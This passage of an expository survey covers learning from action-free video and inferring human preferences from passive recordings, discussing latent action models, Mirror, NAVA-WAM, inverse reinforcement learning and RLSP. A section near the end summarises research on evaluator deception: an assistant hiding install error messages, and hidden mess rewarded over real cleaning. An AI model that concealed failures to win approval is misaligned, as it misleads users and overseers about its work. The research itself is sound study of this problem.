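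*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear model of this kind and connects it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. So if someone walks through the background, the code can capture that movement instead of the demonstrator's action. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds such outside changes to the linear model and shows that minimising the usual prediction error causes the codes to include them.

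A larger code could record both the hand and the camera, but the policy would then have to predict the camera's shaking too. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off with four simulated robots in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They recorded 5,000 trajectories per robot, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours. Starting from LAPO, a 2023 latent-action method, they enlarged the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers and made several other changes. The codes became eight times better, as measured by how well a linear function could recover the true actions from them, but the performance of the resulting policies at most doubled.

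Using action labels in the first stage as well as the last helped more. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, performance improved by a factor of 4.2 on average, reaching 44% of what behaviour cloning achieved with every action labelled. ELA also uses its labels while learning the codes. But when Nikulin and colleagues trained the codes mainly on three of the robots and took the labels from the fourth, the policy did no better than behaviour cloning from those labels alone. Codes learned from human videos may also fail to transfer to robots.

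In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025), LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 when the background moved, and by a factor of 4.4 when the camera position and colours also changed.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAM*, measured the camera's effect on the codes directly. Their videos came mostly from head-mounted cameras, where a cup can move across the picture because a hand pushes it or because the wearer turns. For each of 605 pairs of frames, they gave the encoder E three inputs: the first frame twice (o, o), both real frames (o, o′), and the first frame with a copy distorted to imitate a change of view (o, ô). They then calculated

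median ‖E(o, ô) − E(o, o)‖ / median ‖E(o, o′) − E(o, o)‖

after putting all the numbers in the code on a common scale. A ratio of 1 means that the artificial change of view, in which nobody acts, alters the code as much as a typical real transition does. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.60 for seven earlier models, including LAOM, the modified LAPO of Nikulin and colleagues.

Ding and colleagues reduced this ratio to 0.77 with their model, EgoLAM. During training, the measured movement of the wearer's wrists must be predictable from the code, while the decoder receives the camera's movement as a separate input. Another network learns to estimate the camera's translation and rotation from the code. As in third-person imitation, training reverses the sign of this network's signal before it reaches the encoder, which discourages the encoder from putting camera information in the code. EgoLAM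 is also trained on distorted views like those in the test. Without them, its ratio rises to 1.13, so part of its advantage comes from training on similar distortions.

The ratio also depends on the strength of the distortion, and the real transitions include head movements, so a comparison on real head turns is a useful check. During large turns, wrist displacement recovered from EgoLAM's codes had an average error of 5.47 cm, compared with 9.63 cm for LAPA, an earlier model trained to predict pixels. During small turns, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.73 and 2.83 cm. The wearers' heads also changed position by different amounts in large and small turns, so turning alone may not explain the gap.

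Recognising what someone is doing is a poor test of a latent action code, because a code can pass it while capturing little of the movement. LAOM's codes identified the category of a human action in 71% of cases but explained only about 6% of the variance in wrist movement, compared with 53% for EgoLAM. A rising cup, for example, can reveal that someone is lifting it without showing how the hand moves. A code that captures wrist movement can still miss the goal, because it describes a lift equally well whether the person wants to drink or to clear the table.

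A fixed difference between viewpoints has to be handled separately. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) does this by training the latent action codes for the same movement to match across cameras.

### Acting out a generated video

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a system that divides the work differently, between two networks. A planner predicts the next frames from the frames so far and, optionally, a description of the task. A video-to-action model then infers which action leads from the current frame to the predicted one. This model is an inverse dynamics model, as in BCO, and receives no information about the task.

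Training goes through these steps:

1. Start with a planner that has already learned from videos, and an untrained video-to-action model.
2. Generate the next frames from what the agent has actually observed.
3. Let the video-to-action model guess the action, add some random noise, and carry it out.
4. Store the action with the frame that really followed.
5. Train the video-to-action model to infer the stored action from the real frames, and return to step 2.

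Suppose the planner's next frame shows a broken block, but the agent jumps. The stored frames still show what a jump looks like, so the failure is a valid training example. The planner keeps proposing a broken block until noise produces the right action, and the video-to-action model can then learn that action. An agent that explored at random would first have to find its way to the block.

If the planner were perfect and the agent reached every predicted state, the agent would move from each state to the next with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. From the same starting states, it would therefore have the same transition occupancy. GAIfO is designed to achieve the same result with its discriminator. Mirror differs in states the demonstrator never visited, where its planner can use everything else it learned from video.

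### Separating Mirror's skill from its goal

Ryu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter planner on about 2,900 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Without training it further on these tasks, they gave it ten short instructions, such as to chop down a tree, in two new worlds. They combined the same planner with video-to-action models trained in three different ways, and made ten attempts per instruction.

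| Training of the video-to-action model | All ten tasks | Chop tree | Dig ground (first world) | Place blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 42% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Self-improvement | 64% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Recorded human actions | 71% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

The agents all used the same planner and took their goals from the same instructions, so the differences between them reflect motor skill. After self-improvement, the agent came close to one that had learned from recorded human actions, though it was worse at placing blocks than the agent trained on random movements.

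Another experiment used new goals in simulated robot tasks. With a single cube, Mirror's video-to-action model succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 25% for a model trained on random movements. In a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, the model trained on random movements did better, succeeding in 50% of trials compared with 33% for Mirror's. In both cases, an oracle planner supplied future frames from an expert already pursuing the new goal. The experiment therefore tested whether motor skill carried over, and the agent did not have to infer the goal.

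The open-ended Minecraft tasks are more informative because the planner received no text in them. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned it on videos of people doing one task, and the video-to-action model then practised for five hours of game time. In 11 new worlds, the agent found a cave in 82% of attempts. In four of the worlds (36%), it placed water to make a waterfall and ended the episode facing it, as people do before taking a picture. It never succeeded in building an animal pen or a village house.

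A recorded route would be useless in a new landscape, so the successes are evidence that the agent learned the outcome as well as the movements. This evidence is limited to outcomes that the videos show in many settings. The test also didn't score beauty, although the task asked for a beautiful waterfall.

### How strongly the planner holds to a goal

A planner trained on human videos predicts what people usually do next, which may not be what the goal requires. Ryu and colleagues found that it often abandoned the current goal after repeated failures, and sometimes moved on to the next subgoal without completing the current one. They corrected this with guidance, which exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the task description. In idealised form, the probability of a future video x becomes proportional to

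p(x) · [p(x | goal) / p(x)]ʷ

where w sets the strength. Suppose that people who find a crate in a passage turn back in 10% of all videos, and in 20% of those with the caption "walk to the door". With w = 1, the planner turns back 20% of the time. With w = 7, the value Ryu and colleagues used for text, turning back gets a weight of 0.1 · 2⁷ = 12.8 and everything else 0.9 · (0.8/0.9)⁷ = 0.39. The planner now turns back 97% of the time.

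Guidance can thus make an agent persistent without giving it a reward. This works here only because some videos show people turning back, and the caption makes turning back more likely. If the caption made waiting at the crate more likely, guidance would strengthen waiting instead.

The designers also supplied the order of subgoals for the longest task, finding a diamond. A hand-written program read the agent's inventory and chose one of 16 subgoals, such as making a stone pickaxe. After about 140 hours of game time, the self-improving agent made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of 128 hour-long episodes but never obtained a diamond. When the agent used a video-to-action model trained on human actions, it found a diamond in 5.5% of episodes.

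Mirror received no task rewards, and the self-improving version never trained on the players' actions. However, game logs helped divide the human videos into subgoals, and training episodes ended early if the agent missed certain milestones. Ryu and colleagues argue that these deadlines were too loose to act like a reward.

### Pre-training the action network itself

*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NAVA-WAM, which uses video prediction to prepare a policy for training with real commands. NAVA-WAM connects a pretrained video network to a smaller action network. During pre-training, the video network stays fixed and predicts a later frame using signals from the action network. The action network can reduce the prediction error only by learning to represent what changes between frames. It then learns from labelled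 robot demonstrations to output commands.

The goal arrives as a language instruction. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, NAVA-WAM trained on 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes and succeeded in 73.6% of trials in randomly altered ones. The best earlier system in the comparison reached 55.7%. Little of this lead comes from the action-free pre-training:

| Labelled demonstrations per task | No action-free pre-training | Latent-action pre-training | NAVA-WAM |
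|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.5% | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 25 | 67.6% | 65.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

With 50 demonstrations, the same system without action-free pre-training was already 14 percentage points ahead of the best earlier system. The pre-training added another 3.9 points, and 6.0 points with only ten demonstrations.

On a real robot arm, NAVA-WAM succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, compared with 10 and 8 for two other systems. It placed a cube on the left side of a bowl in four of five trials, while the others failed every time. This is evidence that it followed the instruction better. The comparison doesn't show whether action-free video was the reason, because the systems also differed in other ways.

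An and colleagues also examined what the action network had learned before it received any commands. They used its internal signals for a movement in one scene to predict the next frame in another, and the predicted frame reproduced the movement. This is useful for learning motor control, but closer to trajectory copying than to goal recovery. If the original movement was a reach to the right for a cup, repeating it in a scene with the cup on the left would take the hand away from the cup.

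### Where each system gets its goal

The three systems use action-free video for different purposes, and in most cases the goal comes from elsewhere:

| System and task | What the action-free video provides | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| ELA | Codes for the policy to imitate | The choice of task for fine-tuning |
| Mirror, short instructions | Predictions of what people do next | Text prompt |
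| Mirror, diamond | Predictions of what people do next | Text prompts from a hand-written program |
| Mirror, open-ended Minecraft tasks | Predictions of what people do next | Videos of the task |
| NAVA-WAM | A starting point for the action network | Language instruction |

Ryu and colleagues compare Mirror with systems that use task labels or goal images. Dreamer V4, a Minecraft agent, receives a label for its current subgoal. Grounding trains a policy to reach goal images. On the new robot goals, it succeeded in at most 5% of trials, even with images from an oracle planner.

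The videos alone specified what to achieve only in the open-ended Minecraft tasks. To test whether a video-prediction planner recovers goals, one could fine-tune it on videos of people who all walk around the left side of a wall to a door, then block that side and give no instruction. The planner might generate a detour because it had learned from unrelated videos that people walk around obstacles. The detour would therefore show that the planner had learned the goal from the fine-tuning videos only if the planner headed for the door more often than one that was not fine-tuned on them.

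## Inferring human preferences from passive recordings

A robot that learns to reach a door needs to know only one goal. Some researchers want machines to learn from human behaviour what people care about in general, so that the machines can act for people's benefit in situations nobody has demonstrated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes in his book *Human Compatible* that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are. His third principle, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences.

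One argument for the proposal is that people are bad at stating objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps and re-cleans the same dirt. People's actions can reveal wishes they would never think to write down, and an enormous number of these actions are already on video.

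The machine is supposed to learn people's preferences without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that sees people heading for the coffee pot every morning should learn that they want coffee without coming to want it itself.

Behaviour can include speech, purchases and commands. A passive recording is a narrower kind of evidence, because the person isn't acting for the learner's benefit and the learner can't ask questions.

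### A cook who leaves out the coriander

Suppose a video shows a cook following a printed curry recipe. The last line says to scatter chopped coriander over the dish, but she serves it without any. A program that infers from this that she prefers curry without coriander relies on several assumptions that the video may not support.

| Assumption | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|
| The camera showed every step | She stirred the coriander in while her back hid the pan |
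| She could have added it | There was none in the kitchen |
| She knew about it | The last line was overleaf and she never turned the page |
| Adding it would have cost her little | Guests were waiting, and chopping takes time |
| She did what she meant to do | She forgot |
| She was following her own taste | One of the guests dislikes coriander |

The cost alone can reverse the conclusion. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If coriander is worth v to the cook and chopping it costs her c, such a cook leaves it out with a probability of

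1 / (1 + exp(v − c))

A cook who likes coriander (v = 2) but finds chopping a nuisance (c = 3) would leave it out 73% of the time, and so would a cook who dislikes coriander (v = −1) and doesn't mind chopping (c = 0). Their videos would show the same behaviour, however many were recorded. If both cooks had ready-chopped coriander, the first would leave it out only 12% of the time, and the second still 73%.

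What a program infers about someone's preferences also depends on what it assumes about mistakes and obstacles. Suppose a video shows a cook making one curry without coriander, and 20% of cooks dislike coriander and always leave it out. If the others leave it out of 10% of their curries, the probability that this cook dislikes it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. If the others leave it out half of the time, because they are often in a hurry or have run out, the probability is only 33%. The difference comes entirely from what the program assumes about cooks who like coriander, since the video is the same in both cases.

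A learner that copies the trajectory needs none of these assumptions, but it leaves coriander out of every curry, even when the kitchen has coriander and the guests love it.

Even a correctly inferred preference may reveal little about what the cook values. If she skipped the coriander to serve dinner on time, she preferred speed that evening but may still value careful cooking. Researchers often ignore this distinction. Of the alignment papers reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% start from principles instead.

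### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program can infer if it doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward fit the person's policy π if

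p(R) = π

Even a program that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, including those that never came up, couldn't work out the person's reward function from that knowledge alone. For every possible reward function, there is a planner (a way of choosing actions based on a reward function) that would produce the same behavior.

In the ring of ten cells, reward A gives 1 for each step spent staying at G. A demonstrator with this reward who plans perfectly goes left to G, or right if a crate blocks the left side. A demonstrator with reward −A, who loses 1 for each of those steps but always picks the worst possible plan, behaves the same way in every version of the ring. Observing the demonstrator in several environments can distinguish reward A from reward B, which rewards the recorded steps, but it can't distinguish A from −A. A robot that inferred −A and maximised it would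 never go to G.

One might hope to solve the problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The cook wants nothing, and her planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
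- She gets −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts from any explanation that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π and takes only a few extra instructions. Turning π into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The same reasoning applies to reversing the reward. If R and p fit, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p, and the flip adds very little to the program.

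The reward for doing whatever π does encodes trajectory copying. This reward resembles the one Cao and colleagues found for a demonstrator who never looks ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a person is complicated, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They support this with examples instead of a proof. Irrelevant numbers can change how much people are willing to pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. This part of the argument is therefore open to dispute. But even if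 the sensible explanation is simple, its reversal is about equally simple in any language that can express a change of sign briefly.

### Assumptions, other data and weaker aims

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for this inference. People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions. The 18-month-olds who pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing an adult's hand slip off may already have made one. A machine could use such assumptions too if someone could write them down.

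Noisy rationality is the most common one. It rules out −A, because someone who is even roughly good at getting what they want wouldn't keep going to a place they hate. But it treats mistakes as random, and people often repeat them. Suppose cooks who like coriander forget it in 10% of curries, independently each time. The chance that such a cook forgets it in five curries in a row is 1 in 100,000, so a program that saw five curries without it would put the probability that the cook dislikes coriander close to 1. But if she left it out each time because she never turned the page of her recipe, the five omissions are all the same mistake.

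Some researchers therefore model specific errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and others that infers preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also describe a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors. Such models can represent a cook who always forgets the same step, but there must still be a reason to conclude that she forgot it.

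Another option is to collect different data, for example by asking the cook whether she likes coriander. Her answer is also behaviour, so the program would have to assume that she understood the question and answered honestly. That assumption is often easier to justify than one about why she left something out.

Asking people to compare two fragments of behaviour can also leave the reward ambiguous. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines the standard model, in which people prefer the fragment with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it spends in a maze, so it should leave quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the robot gains 1 per step and should stay inside. The totals of any two ten-step fragments differ by the same amount under both rewards, so comparing fragments of equal length can't show which reward is right.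 Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing fragments of different lengths.

One could also infer a person's preferences from how she makes a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be calling because his confidence suggests he has an even stronger hand. She takes the same action under two exactly opposite rewards. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step meant, could tell which reward she had, but a video of the table doesn't show those steps.

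The remaining option is to aim for less than the full reward. Any explanation that fits the cook's policy predicts what she will do next equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that computing the best behaviour only requires a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Differences such as reward shaping are then harmless, but a reversed reward is still a problem because its optimal policies are usually quite different.

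### What a teacher shows and a filmed person does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to passive observation for another reason. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator does the task efficiently, but an efficient demonstration can leave out things the robot needs to learn. Someone who makes coffee as usual while a robot watches doesn't show it where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate for too long.

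They therefore model learning as a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ, the parameters of that reward. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Because the human benefits from what the robot does later, she may accept a slightly worse result now to make her preferences clearer.

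In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. Anyone with a θ below 0.5 would do the same, so the robot's average estimate of θ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth only 1, but a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

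Making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and the mixed plan is worth 51 for any θ, so the mixed plan is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A teacher makes one of each when θ is between these two values, while someone who ignores the robot does so only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Averaged over all values of θ, the gain is small, from 69 to about 69.3. The example is more useful for showing that what a robot can infer from a recording depends on whether the person was teaching it. Two staples show that θ is below 0.446 if the person was teaching the robot, but only that θ is below 0.5 if the person wasn't thinking of the robot. A robot that mistook ordinary footage for a lesson would rule out 0.49 even if it was the true value. Much online video falls between these cases. A cook who films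 a tutorial is teaching, but her lesson is meant for people, who already know things like the fact that a pan can be hot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared efficient and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. In the example they illustrate, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive one visited both valuable areas. Across the experiment, instructive demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and led to better behaviour. But both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one took account of how the robot would learn, so people who don't know how the robot learns may teach it less well.

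*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a faster way to solve such games, which also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In the paper's larger games, the human again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, which increased the value to the human.

### Preferences in the state of a room

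The strongest case for passive evidence comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019), which infers people's preferences from the state in which they have left a room, without footage of anyone acting. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care to avoid it.

Their method, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), looks for the reward that makes the observed state most likely. Let s₀ be the state the robot finds and θ the weights of the reward. Then

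p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every past trajectory τ that ends in s₀. The method assumes that the person who was there, Alice, was noisily rational. It starts with a guess for θ, works out how likely each possible past would be, and adjusts θ to make pasts that end in s₀ more likely.

Suppose Alice can reach a door by three equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives each trip with probability 2/3. If she cares a lot, it always survives. Starting from even odds, the probability that she cares is 60% if the vase is intact after one trip, and 1 / (1 + (2/3)¹⁰), or 98%, if it is intact after ten. The robot needs a rough estimate of how long she has been there, but not a recording of the trips.

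Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated worlds. The robot received a written reward that usually left out something Alice cared about, and RLSP added the inferred reward to it. They compared this robot with three others. One followed only the written reward. The other two followed it too, but one avoided changing its surroundings and the other avoided making other states harder to reach. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

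| Situation | Written reward only | Avoids changes | Keeps states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train on the route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, no written reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, written reward mentions the train | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, written reward omits the train | No | No | No | Yes |
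| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The apple test is a clear case of goal recovery because the robot had no trajectory to copy. It found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted to harvest apples, and went on harvesting.

In the last test, the vase was so far from any sensible route Alice could have taken that it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The intact vase was therefore no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. The evidence in the battery tests was also ambiguous. One battery was missing and the train was running, so RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries.

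These tests were easier than a real home would be, because the robot knew exactly how its world worked and the designers had listed the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. The inference also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been there, since two apples collected in a few steps suggest that she wants apples, while two in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares. People can also value a state they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which RLSP would not identify as something people want.

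*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots by training models that run backwards from the observed state. These models still needed a simulator and were hard to train. From a single snapshot of a two-legged robot balancing on its front leg, the learner learned to balance this way fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The snapshot included joint speeds, which a photograph wouldn't show.

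The running tests are weaker evidence that simulating the past helps. With one snapshot of a robot running backwards, the full method scored 5,730. A much simpler method, which rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshot, scored 12,443, close to the 13,361 of the policy that produced the snapshot. The simpler method failed on the balancing task, so simulating the past seems to help when a single snapshot doesn't show the whole skill.

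Lindner and colleagues also describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that inferred that Bob prefers the mess would leave it alone or even restore it. The method assumes that a single person produced the observed state, but the state of a shared kitchen may be a compromise that none of its users likes.

### What people do not film

A preference leaves evidence in a recording only if it affected what happened in front of the camera. If a cook decided against lamb before she started filming, the video can't show whether she dislikes it, can't afford it or doesn't eat meat. To infer a preference from a choice, a program has to know the alternatives, and people have often rejected them earlier and somewhere else.

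The consequences may also not appear in the video. Suppose the recording ends with everyone enjoying the curry, and an hour later a guest has an allergic reaction to one of the ingredients. The cook will never use that ingredient again, but a learner that has only the video will treat the meal as a success.

People also rarely film private activities such as taking medicine, arguing about money or comforting a friend, so these have an occupancy near zero in a video collection. A distribution-matching learner can't tell them apart from activities that people avoid.

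The footage people share is not a random sample of what they film. Suppose half of all attempts to toss a pancake succeed, and people upload 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures. Then 45% of all attempts are uploaded successes and 5% are uploaded failures, so tossing appears to work 90% of the time. More videos from the same source would only make the program assign higher confidence to the wrong figure.

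This error can distort what the program infers about other people. If a cook turns her pancakes with a spatula, the program may conclude that she dislikes tossing them, since tossing seems so reliable. She may just want to avoid dropping one. If the program knew the upload rates, it could divide each share by its rate (0.45 / 0.9 and 0.05 / 0.1) and recover the true proportion of one half. But the video collection doesn't show how many clips people deleted.

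### When human judges see only part of the result

People could correct some of these errors by watching the trained machine and judging its behaviour, but they may not see everything either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for human evaluators who compare a system's attempts, but not for learning from demonstrations.

In one example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages. A user who sees no error may assume that the installation went well and prefer that attempt. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

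The same could happen in a kitchen. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 1 and a kitchen with its mess hidden behind a cereal box is worth −1. An evaluator can't see behind the box, but believes that a kitchen that looks clean has a 90% chance of being clean. She therefore values both kitchens at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which overvalues the messy one by 1.8 and undervalues the clean one by 0.2. If hiding the mess makes the kitchen look clean more reliably than cleaning does, training on her judgements favours hiding it.

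Lang and colleagues prove that when such training produces suboptimal behaviour, the system makes itself look better than it is, sacrifices performance to look good, or both. The proof assumes that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees. They also find that if the learner knows exactly how the evaluator forms her beliefs, her judgements are sometimes enough to identify the best behaviour, but not always.

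A learner also needs a similar model when the demonstrator's view is limited, although these theorems don't cover that case. If the salt is behind the flour, the cook may leave it out because she can't see it. To interpret the omission, the learner would need to know what she saw, which may differ from what the camera recorded.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

Recordings will often leave more than one reward possible. Most methods pick one that fits and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss instead. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward. The learner chooses the x that minimises

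max L(r, x), over all rewards r that fit the evidence

In the ring, rewards A and B both fit the recorded walk. With the crate in place, going right to G is worth 5.31 under either reward, while pacing near the crate is worth 0 under A and 6.16 under B. Going right loses at most 0.85, which happens if B is the true reward, but pacing can lose up to 5.31 if A is. A learner that has to choose between the two therefore goes right, even though it doesn't know which reward the demonstrator had.

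This depends on which rewards the learner considers possible. Suppose it knows that the reward is either A or −A but assumes nothing about how rational the demonstrator is, so the recorded walk fits both, and suppose it can only go right or stand still. Going right could lose up to 5.31 if the demonstrator hates G, and standing still could lose just as much if the demonstrator wants to reach it. Because the worst cases are equally bad, the method can't choose between the two actions. The method can handle several possible goals, but it still needs an assumption about how people pursue them.

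Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their algorithm with a simulated person who values three objects along a road. The algorithm must estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but one demonstration and five comparisons leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data could give an error of up to 1.64.

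The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which policy the person prefers. If the assumptions behind the range are correct, a designer can see from it that the machine needs more evidence. A method that returned only one reward would not show this uncertainty.

### Predicted motion as a preference

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a model that tracks objects in videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint and learns to predict how points in the scene will move next. A robot earns a reward when its actions move the objects in the predicted way. The paper treats these predicted movements as the demonstrator's "one-step preferences".

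Following the objects instead of the hands makes sense for a robot with a different body, because a gripper can lift a cup along the same path that a hand would. The robot estimates the long-term value of its actions from its own experience, since a value function trained only on human videos might be wrong for scenes with a robot in them.

But the movements people usually make with an object aren't always the ones they want to make. A reward for matching the next movement is closer to reward B than to reward A. After enough videos of the cook, the model would predict that the coriander stays on the shelf, whether she dislikes it or has never turned the page.
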